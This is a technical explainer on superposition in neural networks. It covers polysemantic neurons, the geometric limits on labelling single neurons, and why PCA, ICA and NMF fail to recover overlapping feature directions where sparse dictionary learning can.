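# What superposition means for interpreting neural networks neuron by neuron

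## Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, the numbers used in those steps. The developers of a language model can print every number it computes, but they cannot say what most of those numbers represent. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with behavioural testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs.

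Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more things than it has neurons. If it holds, some neurons must stand for several things at once. This would complicate the first step in explaining a network from its smallest working parts up, which is to find out what each neuron responds to.

### Neurons, activations and the residual stream

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. "Activation" can also mean the whole list of these numbers at one layer, which can be represented as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension per neuron.

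Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which runs from the first layer to the last. Every layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which processes each token's vector separately. Both modules read the residual stream and add their output to it, so at any depth the stream equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier modules. This view of transformers comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

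The MLP block in its standard form computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the residual-stream vector. The matrix W₁ turns it into a much longer list of numbers, the nonlinear function σ acts on each entry of that list separately, and W₂ turns the result back into a vector that fits the stream. The entries of the long list, after σ, are the transformer's neurons. Each neuron thus has one row of W₁, with which it reads the stream, and one column of W₂, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation.

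### What reading neuron by neuron would involve

Barez and colleagues give a simple example of a successfully interpreted neuron. Its activation is large when the current token is the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and artificially raising or lowering it pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things. The label "blue" therefore describes both when the neuron is active and what it does. Someone with such a label for every neuron could then study the connections between them to find circuits, which are subsets of the network's units and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. In an image classifier, for example, a neuron for dog heads might take input from neurons for snouts and fur. The work would be long but finite, because a network has a fixed number of neurons.

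Many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, clearly correspond to visual properties such as curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022).

A layer's activations form a vector, which can be described in any coordinate system. The nonlinearity σ gives a reason to prefer the neuron basis, in which each axis is one neuron, and to expect single neurons to mean something. If a layer of two neurons receives the sums (1, −1), the ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the sums counterclockwise by 45 degrees, applying the ReLU, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. The result depends on the coordinate system in which the ReLU is applied, so the neuron axes matter to what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues call a coordinate system that matters in this way a privileged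 basis.

The residual stream has no such step. If the whole stream were rotated and the weights that read from it and write to it were adjusted to match, the model would behave identically but have quite different coordinates. So there is little reason to expect meaningful properties to line up with the stream's individual coordinates, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) notes.

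In practice, though, the stream's coordinates are special to some degree. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) provisionally attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A follow-up, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, supports this explanation. In a 12-million-parameter model, the effect disappeared when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam. So the stream's coordinates get their special status from training, not from the architecture as neurons do.

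A privileged basis only makes it sensible to ask what a neuron means. It does not guarantee that the neuron has one clean meaning.

### Features and directions

If a neuron means something, its meaning is usually described as a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curve here". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three and wrote their paper with this one in mind: a feature is a property that would get its own neuron in a large enough network.

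Most of this literature also assumes that a network represents a feature as a direction in activation space. Each feature i has a vector Wᵢ, and if the features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if gender were a direction in the space. A neuron with a single clean meaning is then the special case in which a feature's vector points along that neuron's axis.

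This assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that networks represent some concepts as directions, and there is plenty of evidence for it. Barez and colleagues list several counterexamples to the strong version, that directions are enough to represent every concept.

Feature sparsity means that only a few of all possible features are active on any one input. This is plausible for text and images, since few sentences are about any particular footballer and most photographs contain no floppy ears.

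### More features than neurons

Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. If a network has to represent three equally important and equally sparse features there, the best it can do is space their directions evenly, 120 degrees apart.

A feature can be read back by projecting the activation vector onto that feature's arrow and applying a ReLU. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with three features in two dimensions. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three projections are 1, −½ and −½. The two negative numbers are interference, false signals that arise because the arrows overlap. The ReLU removes them, so recovery is perfect. If two features are active together, each reads as ½ and the third as 0, so the right features are recovered at half strength. If all three are equally active,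 the arrows cancel and the vector is zero, so no method can distinguish this case from an empty input.

So the arrangement works as long as features rarely coincide, and an even smaller example by Shi and colleagues quantifies this. It stores two on-or-off features in a single number, the first minus the second. A positive number means the first feature is present, a negative number means the second is, and the code fails only when both are. If each feature is independently present with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p². Using the number for one feature alone and always guessing that the other is absent gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever p is below one half, and for features that are present one time in a hundred its error is fifty times smaller.

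In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap. This requires both sparse features and a nonlinear step, such as the ReLU, to filter out the interference.

*Toy Models of Superposition* tested whether training would find such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues generated artificial inputs in which each feature was zero with some probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. They trained very small networks to pass these inputs through a layer with fewer dimensions than features (20 into 5, for example) and then reconstruct them. A network without a ReLU at the output kept only the most important features, as many as it had dimensions. A network with a ReLU did the same when features were dense, but as they became sparser it represented more of them, first as pairs of opposite arrows and then in triangles, pentagons and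 other regular shapes, switching abruptly from one arrangement to the next. When the researchers also put a ReLU on the middle layer, giving it proper neurons, some neurons served one feature and others several, sometimes within the same network, and the share serving several rose with sparsity. These results show that superposition can occur in networks of a few dozen units at most, trained on data built to have sparse, independent features. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

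If real networks work this way, the features are still in the activations, and the difficulty is finding their directions. Most researchers have used a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a list much longer than the number of dimensions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one in *Towards Monosemanticity* to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

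### Polysemantic neurons and their possible causes

Superposition is a proposed explanation for polysemanticity, the observation that some neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. A neuron that responds to only one thing is called monosemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation of polysemanticity in machine learning back to 2016 and credits its popularity to a 2017 article by Olah and colleagues, which described a neuron that responds to both animal faces and car bodies.

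Superposition predicts polysemantic neurons. If there are more features than neurons, and each feature affects at least one neuron, then at least one neuron must respond to two or more features. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, since neurons can become polysemantic in several other ways.

Rotation is the simplest way for neurons to become polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features that lie along two neuron axes and rotate both by 45 degrees, so that each neuron responds to both features. The features are still at right angles, so they don't interfere, and rotating them back would give each its own neuron again. No change of coordinates can do this under superposition, where there are more features than neurons. The nonlinearity should discourage rotation because it favors features that line up with neurons. But this effect may be small when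 features are sparse, because misalignment matters mainly when two features are active together, which is rare.

Features can also end up on the same neuron by accident. Lecomte and colleagues found shared neurons even in networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. According to Shi and colleagues' account of this work, the random weights at the start of training can associate several features with the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activations then keeps them there. Lecomte and colleagues showed this in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models. A polysemantic neuron is therefore not necessarily a sign that a network has too few neurons for its features.

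The network also may not represent each familiar property with its own direction in activation space. Suppose a layer has to multiply two quantities, x and y. A convenient method uses the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with some neurons tracking the sum and others the difference. A researcher who varies x and y one at a time will find neurons that respond to both and may suspect superposition, although the layer has enough neurons to represent the two quantities separately. One could reply that the sum and the difference are the real features and the researcher was looking for the wrong ones. That reply is harder to apply to other codes, because some quantities lie along curved surfaces and some concepts need several dimensions at once.

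Finally, the neuron may have a single meaning that the observer has missed, since it is people who judge whether its inputs are related. A neuron that is active in recipes, contracts and chess notation looks polysemantic until someone notices that it marks the end of a numbered item. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that are coherent and reusable inside a network but have no natural description in human language. A neuron for one of those would look like a jumble even after careful study. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that many of the inputs that seem to show a neuron responding to several concepts contain the same word in different senses, such as "bank" for rivers and for money. A neuron that detects the word in any sense will then count as polysemantic on the usual measures.

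These measures can mislead. For example, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron in the language model GPT-2 as polysemantic if it is among the 30 per cent most active for more than one class of text. On IMDB, a set of film reviews sorted into favourable and unfavourable, the overlap between the two classes' most active neurons exceeds 60 per cent, which the paper takes as a sign of high polysemanticity. But both classes consist of film reviews, so a neuron that responds to talk about films, or to ordinary English prose, would be highly active for both without having unrelated meanings.

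Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model, as Shi and colleagues point out, and Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It is probably still the leading explanation, and toy models provide a detailed account of when a network gains by sharing its neurons, which the other explanations mostly lack. A list of neurons with mixed labels would not be enough to show that superposition is the right explanation for a particular layer. One would also have to find the feature directions, check that they overlap, and show that more features can be read back from the layer than it has dimensions.

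## What the geometry implies for reading single neurons

If a layer stores its features in superposition, some simple algebra limits what anyone can learn from one of its neurons. Suppose the layer has d neurons and represents n features. Its activation vector is then

x = Wf

where f lists the strengths of the features on the current input, and W is a grid of numbers with one column per feature and one row per neuron. Column j is the direction of feature j. Row i contains the weights with which the features reach neuron i, so that neuron's activation is

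xᵢ = Wᵢ₁f₁ + Wᵢ₂f₂ + … + Wᵢₙfₙ

A neuron has one clean meaning if only one weight in its row is nonzero. When n is greater than d, at least one neuron must fail to meet this condition.

Counting alone doesn't rule out a network in which 511 of 512 neurons each represent one feature and the last represents all the others. Such a network would do badly, though, because it couldn't distinguish the features that share a neuron.

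If every feature's direction has length 1, the squared weights in each column add up to 1. Those in the whole grid then add up to n, so the average row has a total of n/d. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. With d = 512 and n = 4,096, the squared weights in an average row total 8, and each feature contributes at most 1. If the features are independent and vary equally, at least seven-eighths of the total variance in the layer's activations comes from features other than each neuron's main one. The fraction could be much lower in a real layer, where features differ in frequency and strength. A neuron that responds to one common feature and a dozen rare ones would seem to respond mainly to the common one most of the time.

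### How much the directions must overlap

Features whose directions are at right angles don't disturb each other, but d dimensions have room for only d such directions. Welch (1974) proved how close to right angles a larger number can get. Take n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, and let the overlap of two directions be the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign. The largest overlap μ then satisfies

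μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

Shi and colleagues sketch the proof. The n-by-n matrix WᵀW contains all the overlaps with their signs. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them are nonzero because W has only d rows. If d numbers add up to n, their squares add up to at least n²/d. The squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries of the matrix, so subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n(n − d)/d for the squared overlaps between different features. There are n(n − 1) of these entries, so the largest is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)).

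For 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the largest overlap is at least 0.041, so at least one pair of directions is no more than about 87.6 degrees apart. If a researcher reads a feature by projecting the activation vector onto its direction, another feature with this overlap and a strength of 1 shifts the reading by only 0.041, but the errors from multiple features add up. Even in the best case, where no overlap exceeds the bound, 20 other features active at strength 1 could shift the reading by as much as 0.83 if their errors all had the same sign. With random signs, the typical shift would be about 0.18.

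Adding more features hardly raises the bound, which approaches 1/√d (0.044 for 512 neurons) as n grows. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves that even d³ directions can be arranged to come within a constant factor of this limit. Random directions come within a further factor of about √(log d), or 2.5 for 512 neurons, so a network doesn't need carefully arranged directions to keep interference low.

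The Welch bound limits any method that projects onto feature directions, even one that knows them all exactly. Rotating the directions leaves their overlaps unchanged, so the bound doesn't depend on how they align with neurons. Some neurons can therefore be clean, meaning that they respond to only one feature. Suppose that 256 of the 512 neurons are clean and each responds to a different feature. The other 3,840 features then have no weight on those neurons and must fit into the remaining 256 dimensions, where the largest overlap is at least 0.060. If 448 neurons are clean, that minimum rises to 0.124. A layer can have a large majority of clean neurons, but the features that share the other neurons will interfere more.

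Whether features share dimensions depends on how important they are to the network's performance. Shi and colleagues summarise a toy model that Scherlis and colleagues analysed in 2022. Its best solution gives each of the most important features its own dimension, drops the least important features and lets those in between share dimensions.

### A label that misleads

A neuron fires when its activation rises clearly above zero. Suppose one fires on academic citations (1 token in 500), Korean text (1 in 1,000) and HTTP requests (1 in 2,000). Real neurons respond to mixtures like this, but these frequencies are hypothetical. In 2,000 tokens, the neuron fires on average four times on citations, twice on Korean text and once on an HTTP request. The label "citations" is therefore right for 4 of 7 firings, or 57 per cent.

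The label is still informative. A random token has a 0.2 per cent chance of belonging to a citation, and that chance is almost 300 times higher when the neuron fires. But relying on the label for other purposes can cause problems. A researcher who searches all the neuron labels to find out whether the model represents HTTP requests will miss this neuron, and someone who switches it off to stop the model from writing citations may also damage the model's Korean.

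A longer label, "citations, Korean text or HTTP requests", would be accurate but would still leave three possibilities each time the neuron fires. A second neuron can help narrow them down. Suppose it fires on citations and on recipes (1 token in 1,000), but not on Korean text or HTTP requests. If both neurons fire, the token almost certainly belongs to a citation. Otherwise a recipe would have to coincide with Korean text or an HTTP request, which happens 1.5 times in a million tokens if they are independent, compared with 2,000 times for citations. If only the first neuron fires, the token doesn't belong to a citation, and a third neuron that shares only Korean text with the first can distinguish between the two remaining possibilities.

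Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found something similar in Pythia, a family of open language models. As Shi and colleagues describe the study, single neurons in the early layers could distinguish a particular compound word from other word pairs that shared one of its tokens, but the same neurons also responded to unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from the other token combinations in the data. Gurnee and colleagues interpreted this as evidence of superposition, though they didn't try to show that the layer represents more features than it has neurons.

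Small groups of neurons can distinguish many more features than there are neurons. A layer of 512 neurons contains 130,816 different pairs, so each of 4,096 features could have its own pair, with each neuron serving 16 features on average. Hardly any neuron would have a usable label, but checking two neurons would be enough to detect any feature. This works only when few features are active at once. With 20 active, nearly 40 neurons would fire, and roughly 20 absent features would have both of their neurons on by accident. Methods that look for the sparsest combination of features that explains the whole activation vector handle these false detections better.

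### Strong firings and weak ones

The example so far treats all firings alike, but a neuron usually has larger weights for some features than for others. Elhage and colleagues saw this when they trained small networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. As in their simpler networks, pure and mixed neurons could coexist, and the neurons serving the most important features tended to be pure. Many neurons had one "primary" feature with a large weight and one or more "secondary" features with smaller weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations would come almost entirely from its primary feature, and its weaker ones from a mixture. Elhage and colleagues point out that this matches earlier observations that many neurons in language models look interpretable until someone examines their weaker activations.

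Suppose the hypothetical neuron has a weight of 1 for citations, 0.5 for Korean text and 0.3 for HTTP requests, and each feature's strength varies evenly between 0 and 1 when it is present. Only citations can then push the activation above 0.5, ignoring the rare tokens where two features coincide. Below 0.5, the neuron fires five times in 2,000 tokens, and two of these firings are citations. The label "citations" is therefore right for every firing above 0.5 and for 40 per cent of those below it. If each firing is weighted by its activation, the label accounts for about 75 per cent of the neuron's output. A researcher could honestly report any of these figures, or the 57 per cent for all firings, as the label's accuracy.

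A researcher who labels neurons from their strongest examples will therefore tend to see clean meanings even where there is superposition. The labels can still be useful. Someone who wants a citation detector can ignore activations below 0.5 and get very few false alarms, but will miss half of the citations.

### Proved steps and assumed ones

The algebra holds whenever n exceeds d and features are directions. The conclusion that neuron labels will be bad also depends on the features that share a neuron being largely unrelated.

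Nobody has counted the features of a trained language model. Elhage and colleagues argue that there must be a great many, since language models know about people whose names probably appear less than once in a million tokens. The 4,000 features that Bricken and colleagues report are weaker evidence than they seem, because researchers choose the number of directions in a sparse autoencoder before training it.

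Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner give a theoretical reason to expect superposition. They study an autoencoder like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but with an odd power such as t³ in place of the ReLU. Suppose it has d neurons and each feature is present with probability p. Without overlapping directions, the error can fall by at most an amount proportional to pd, and a linear network can do no better. With t³ and overlapping directions, the error can fall by an amount at least proportional to the smaller of pd³ and dp^(1/3). For features present one time in a thousand, this reduction is about 100 times as large, ignoring constants. The theorem describes the best possible weights, which training may not find. It also assumes that all features are equally important and that there are more than d³ of them, or about 134 million for 512 neurons, far more than in any of the examples above.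 It covers only storing features, and computing new features from overlapping ones is harder.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, try to measure the number of features per neuron. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate each of its directions' share of the total activation, pᵢ. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares,

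F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

which equals k if k directions have equal shares. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. In toy models, where the researchers know the right answer, the measure correlated with it at 0.94. Networks trained on algorithmic tasks had at most one effective feature per neuron, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to inputs that weren't sparse.

The measure depends on the quality of the autoencoder, and it gives little weight to rare features. Four directions with shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent count as about 1.2 features. Since a network can put rare features in superposition with the least harm to its performance, a layer could score below 1 and still represent more features than it has neurons.

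The premise that features are directions has exceptions. Engels and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that some language models represent days of the week and months as points on a circle in a two-dimensional plane. Replacing the activations in that plane changed the models' answers on two tasks. A neuron that reads such a circle might respond strongly to Tuesday and more weakly to Monday and Wednesday. Someone expecting a direction for each day would see a mixture of several features, although "early in the week" would be a good label for the neuron. Researchers still disagree about these circles, which could also result from the network squeezing several correlated features together.

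I think the weakest premise is that the features on a neuron are unrelated.

In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, which features were combined seemed to depend on how often they occurred together. Combining features that never coincide does the least harm, so Korean text and HTTP requests would make a good pair. A neuron that responded to both would be hard to label. But when there was too little room to keep frequently co-occurring features at right angles, the models placed them close together, and a neuron near such a cluster would respond to a family of related things that one broad label might cover. These experiments used layers without a nonlinearity, and so without neurons in the strict sense, which makes it hard to predict which tendency would dominate in a transformer's MLP block.

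### Unreadable neurons and the wrong unit

Superposition guarantees that at least one neuron lacks a single clean meaning, but a researcher could still label the clean neurons and use other methods on the rest. The claim that neurons are the wrong unit is much stronger. It implies that an explanation in terms of neurons will be longer or less accurate than one in terms of other directions, even where individual neurons have plausible labels.

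Neurons can be the wrong unit even without superposition, for example when a layer's features are at right angles to each other but rotated away from the neuron axes. Neurons can still be a useful unit in a layer with superposition. In the layer with 448 clean neurons, someone who cared only about the 448 features on them would need to read only those neurons.

For reading single neurons, whether n exceeds d matters less than how many features a typical neuron serves and how many neurons it takes to identify a typical feature. In the layer that gives each feature a pair of neurons, these numbers are 16 and 2. In Pythia, they seem to vary with depth. Gurnee and colleagues had to combine neurons to isolate a compound word in the early layers, but found single neurons that detect French text or program code in the middle layers. Bereska and colleagues estimated that the number of features per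 neuron in the smallest Pythia model peaks in the early MLP layers and then declines. The studies measured different things, and neither establishes how many features there are, but together they suggest that neurons are a worse unit of analysis in the early layers than in the middle ones.

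## Why PCA, ICA and NMF cannot recover superposed features

If single neurons mix features, the next thing to try is finding the feature directions from the activations themselves. Statisticians had methods for splitting data into components long before anyone trained a transformer. Three of the best known are principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Each approximates a table of activations X, with one row per neuron and one column per token, by a product

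X ≈ WF

The columns of W are directions, and F contains the strength of each direction on each token. The methods differ in what they require of W and F, and *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) describes these requirements for PCA and NMF. Superposition has the same form, x = Wf for each token, so a method that found the right W would recover the feature directions.

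The earlier arrangement of three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart, is enough to show where they go wrong. Call the features A, B and C, with directions

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose exactly one of three features is active on each token, always with strength 1, and each is active a third of the time. The activations are then three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle around the origin. This is about as easy as superposition gets, because anyone who plots the data can see the three directions.

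### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. In the example the mean is zero, and the covariance matrix is

(aaᵀ + bbᵀ + ccᵀ)/3 = ½I

where I is the identity matrix. The variance is therefore ½ in every direction, and every pair of perpendicular axes is as good as any other. PCA software will still return a pair, but the choice depends on rounding errors or on which tokens happened to be in the sample.

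Unequal frequencies break the tie, but PCA still doesn't recover all three features. If A is active on half the tokens and B and C on a quarter each, the variance is 0.56 along a and 0.38 at right angles to it, so the leading component is a. The other component must be perpendicular to a. B projects to 0.87 on that axis and C to −0.87, so it matches neither of them. If A is active on only a fifth of the tokens and B and C on two-fifths each, the variances are 0.36 and 0.60, and the axis that mixes B and C becomes the leading component. The feature directions are the same in all three cases, but PCA ranks the axes differently each time.

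Something like this seems to happen with real models. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, using five collections of text. Pairs of autoencoders trained on different collections shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. With PCA, the overlap was mostly 0 and never above 15 per cent.

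PCA can find at most d directions in d dimensions, all at right angles, whereas superposed features number more than d and overlap. It is still useful for finding which dimensions of a layer carry most of the variance.

### Independent component analysis

ICA assumes that the activations are a mixture of independent sources whose distributions are not Gaussian (bell-shaped). A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA rescales the data until the variance is equal in all directions, then rotates the axes until the values along them are as far from Gaussian as possible. PCA cannot do the second step because it relies on differences in variance. ICA can therefore find two independent, sparse features that lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes.

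Standard ICA is "square", meaning it returns as many sources as there are dimensions, so in the example it returns two components for three features. The components it returns depend on how it measures departure from a Gaussian. A common measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the readings divided by the square of their average second power. In the example these averages are 3/8 and ½ in every direction, so the kurtosis is 1.5 everywhere and, like the variance PCA uses, gives no basis for choosing one direction over another.

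Skewness, which is based on the average third power, does better. Along an axis at angle θ from a, that average is ¼cos 3θ, which is largest in absolute value exactly on the lines through a, b and c. A version of ICA that extracts components one at a time could therefore begin with a. But the next component must be perpendicular to a, so it mixes B and C as before.

The example also violates ICA's main assumption, that the features are independent, because a token with A never has B. Even if the three features switched on and off independently with equal probabilities, the kurtosis would still be the same in every direction, and square ICA would still return two components.

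Overcomplete ICA allows more sources than dimensions, and in theory it can identify the directions. If the sources are independent and non-Gaussian and no two directions lie on the same line, the full distribution of the activations determines W, up to the order and scale of its columns. This result assumes unlimited data, and it relies on statistics beyond the variance, which are hard to estimate. Knowing W also does not determine F. With three unknown strengths and only two numbers per token, many values of f give the same activation. Choosing among them takes a further assumption, usually that the sources are sparse. In direct comparisons on language models, PCA and ICA have scored below sparse autoencoders.

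### Non-negative matrix factorisation

NMF requires every entry of W and F to be zero or positive. Components therefore cannot cancel one another, so they tend to look like parts of a whole, such as the eyes and noses in a set of face images.

The directions b and c have negative coordinates, which NMF can't represent. Its best approximation replaces each negative number with zero, so A stays at (1, 0), B becomes (0, 0.87) and C becomes (0, 0), the same as an empty input. This loses 42 per cent of the total squared length of the three points, and adding more components doesn't reduce the loss.

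Barez and colleagues warn that making the data positive before applying NMF may distort the structure of the activation space. Adding 1 to every coordinate moves A, B and C to (2, 1), (0.5, 1.87) and (0.5, 0.13). The shift turns A into a mixture of the other two, equal to 0.27 times the shifted B plus 3.73 times the shifted C. NMF can therefore reproduce all three points perfectly with just two components, the shifted B and C.

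Neurons with a ReLU have no negative activations, so NMF applies to them directly. But with as many components as neurons, NMF can reconstruct the activations perfectly by making each component a single neuron, which is the neuron basis it was meant to improve on. With more components than neurons, there are infinitely many perfect solutions, so a low reconstruction error is no evidence that NMF has found the right directions.

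Semi-NMF drops the non-negativity restriction on W but keeps it on F, so directions can have negative coordinates but strengths can't be negative. In the example, three components with directions a, b and c now fit the data perfectly. The directions −a, −b and −c fit equally well, because a + b + c = 0 means that a equals (−b) + (−c), and similar sums give b and c. Rotating the triangle by any other angle also gives three directions that fit perfectly. A factorisation with more components than dimensions is not unique unless something else constrains it.

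### What semi-NMF found in MLP layers

Semi-NMF can still produce useful features when there are fewer components than neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied it to MLP activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. They extracted 100 to 400 components per layer, using 200 sentences that a language model had written about 20 concepts. They kept only the largest 1 per cent of each component's entries (5 per cent in GPT-2), so each feature in Llama is a group of about 140 neurons.

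A language model then described each feature from the inputs that activated it most strongly, and wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. Each feature's score was the logarithm of the ratio of its average match with the fitting sentences to its average match with the others. With 100 components per layer, more than three-quarters of the features scored above zero. In Llama, the average score fell from 2.99 in the first layer to 0.48 in the last. Overall, the features scored about as well as those of large public sparse autoencoders, or better.

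To test whether the features affect behaviour, Shafran and colleagues amplified them while the model continued the words "I think that". They tried seven strengths and both signs, and a language model rated the results from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. Semi-NMF beat the sparse autoencoders in every layer tested. It often matched or beat a supervised baseline, the difference between average activations on 72 sentences about a concept and 72 unrelated ones. Absolute scores were still low, with Llama's average for concept and fluency combined ranging from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in a later one.

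The comparison with the public autoencoders probably favours semi-NMF, because its features came from sentences written to express 20 clear concepts, while the autoencoder features were 100 sampled at random from very large dictionaries. Autoencoders that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same 200 sentences did worse than semi-NMF, but that is very little data for an autoencoder, and they report that training was unstable.

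In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core group of neurons, and each day also had some neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the model's scores for all seven day names by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying only Thursday's own neurons raised the score for "Thursday" by 4.5 and left the others lower or barely changed. The other days showed a similar, mostly weaker pattern. The model therefore represents "Thursday" with a combination of core neurons and Thursday's own, and no single core neuron identifies the day.

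None of these experiments tests superposition, because even 400 components are far fewer than the number of dimensions. Llama's MLP layers have 14,336 neurons and GPT-2 Small's have 3,072. Shafran and colleagues list larger numbers of components as future work, and Barez and colleagues note that systematic large-scale comparisons with sparse autoencoders remain limited.

### Sparsity as the deciding constraint

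Every rotated triangle reproduces the example's data, but a, b and c need only one active component per token, while any other rotation needs two. The total strength of the active components also differs. For a rotation by φ between 0 and 120 degrees, it is 2cos(60° − φ), which is 1 at either end, 1.73 at 30 degrees and 2 at 60 degrees. A method that selects for fewer active components, or a smaller total strength, will choose the true directions.

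Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field introduced in 1996, builds in this preference. It looks for the W and f that minimise the average over all inputs of

‖x − Wf‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

with every column of W fixed at length 1, so that the strengths can't shrink merely because the directions grow. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength, and the constant λ sets how much it counts. W can have more columns than rows, in which case it is an overcomplete dictionary. Olshausen and Field trained their method on small patches of photographs. The directions it learned looked like short wavy stripes, each with its own position and orientation, much like the patterns to which cells in the visual cortex respond.

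K-means clustering is the same factorisation as sparse coding, but with the requirement that each input uses exactly one component, at strength 1. With three clusters, it solves the example perfectly. But if A and B are sometimes active together, their sum, (0.5, 0.87), is a new point, and k-means needs a new cluster for every such combination, whereas sparse coding can represent the point as a + b.

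A sparse method will recover A and B from the point a + b only if strengths can't be negative. Because a + b + c = 0, the point is also −c, so a method that allows negative strengths would report C with strength −1, which uses one component instead of two and has half the total strength. With non-negative strengths, the explanation with the smallest total strength is A and B at full strength, whereas projection followed by a ReLU recovered them at only half. Requiring non-negative strengths therefore helps, although requiring non-negative directions does harm.

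### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparsity gave the right answer in one small case, which raises the general question of when activations that are sums of a few features have only one sparse explanation. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general result under what they call the spark condition, which requires that different combinations of at most k active features always give different activations.

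If only one feature is ever active (k = 1), as in the example, the condition requires that no two directions lie on the same line. If another three-column dictionary also reproduces the data with one active component per token, each of the points a, b and c must be a multiple of one of its columns. The three points lie on three different lines, so each needs its own column. These three data points therefore determine the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its columns.

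The condition fails in the example if two features can be active together, because a + b and −c are the same point. In general, the condition requires every set of 2k directions to be linearly independent, so a layer needs at least 2k dimensions.

For larger k, the proof is harder and assumes much more data. Hillar and Sommer show that k + 1 random samples from every possible set of k active features are enough, which comes to roughly 10⁵⁵ samples for 4,096 features with 20 active. This is an upper bound on the number needed, and they expect that it could be lowered. Given enough data, any algorithm that reconstructs the activations with at most k active components per input must have found the true dictionary.

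In one experiment, researchers used a random matrix to compress patches of natural images to half as many numbers, then applied sparse coding to the compressed data. The learned directions looked like noise. But when they correlated each component's strength with the original, uncompressed images, the familiar stripes reappeared. Similarly, the directions of superposed features might look meaningless in terms of neurons, even though the inputs that activate them make sense.

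Hillar and Sommer compare dictionaries of the same size and the same sparsity, and nobody knows either number for a language model. Peng and colleagues relax this requirement. They assume that the activations are exact sums of at most k features with non-negative strengths, that the features occur in rich enough combinations, and that

‖Wv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ > 0 and every list of strengths v with at most 2k nonzero entries. This inequality is a stricter form of the spark condition, because it also rules out near-collisions. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary that satisfies the inequality can describe the activations exactly with fewer than k active features. One with fewer directions must sometimes use at least 2k.

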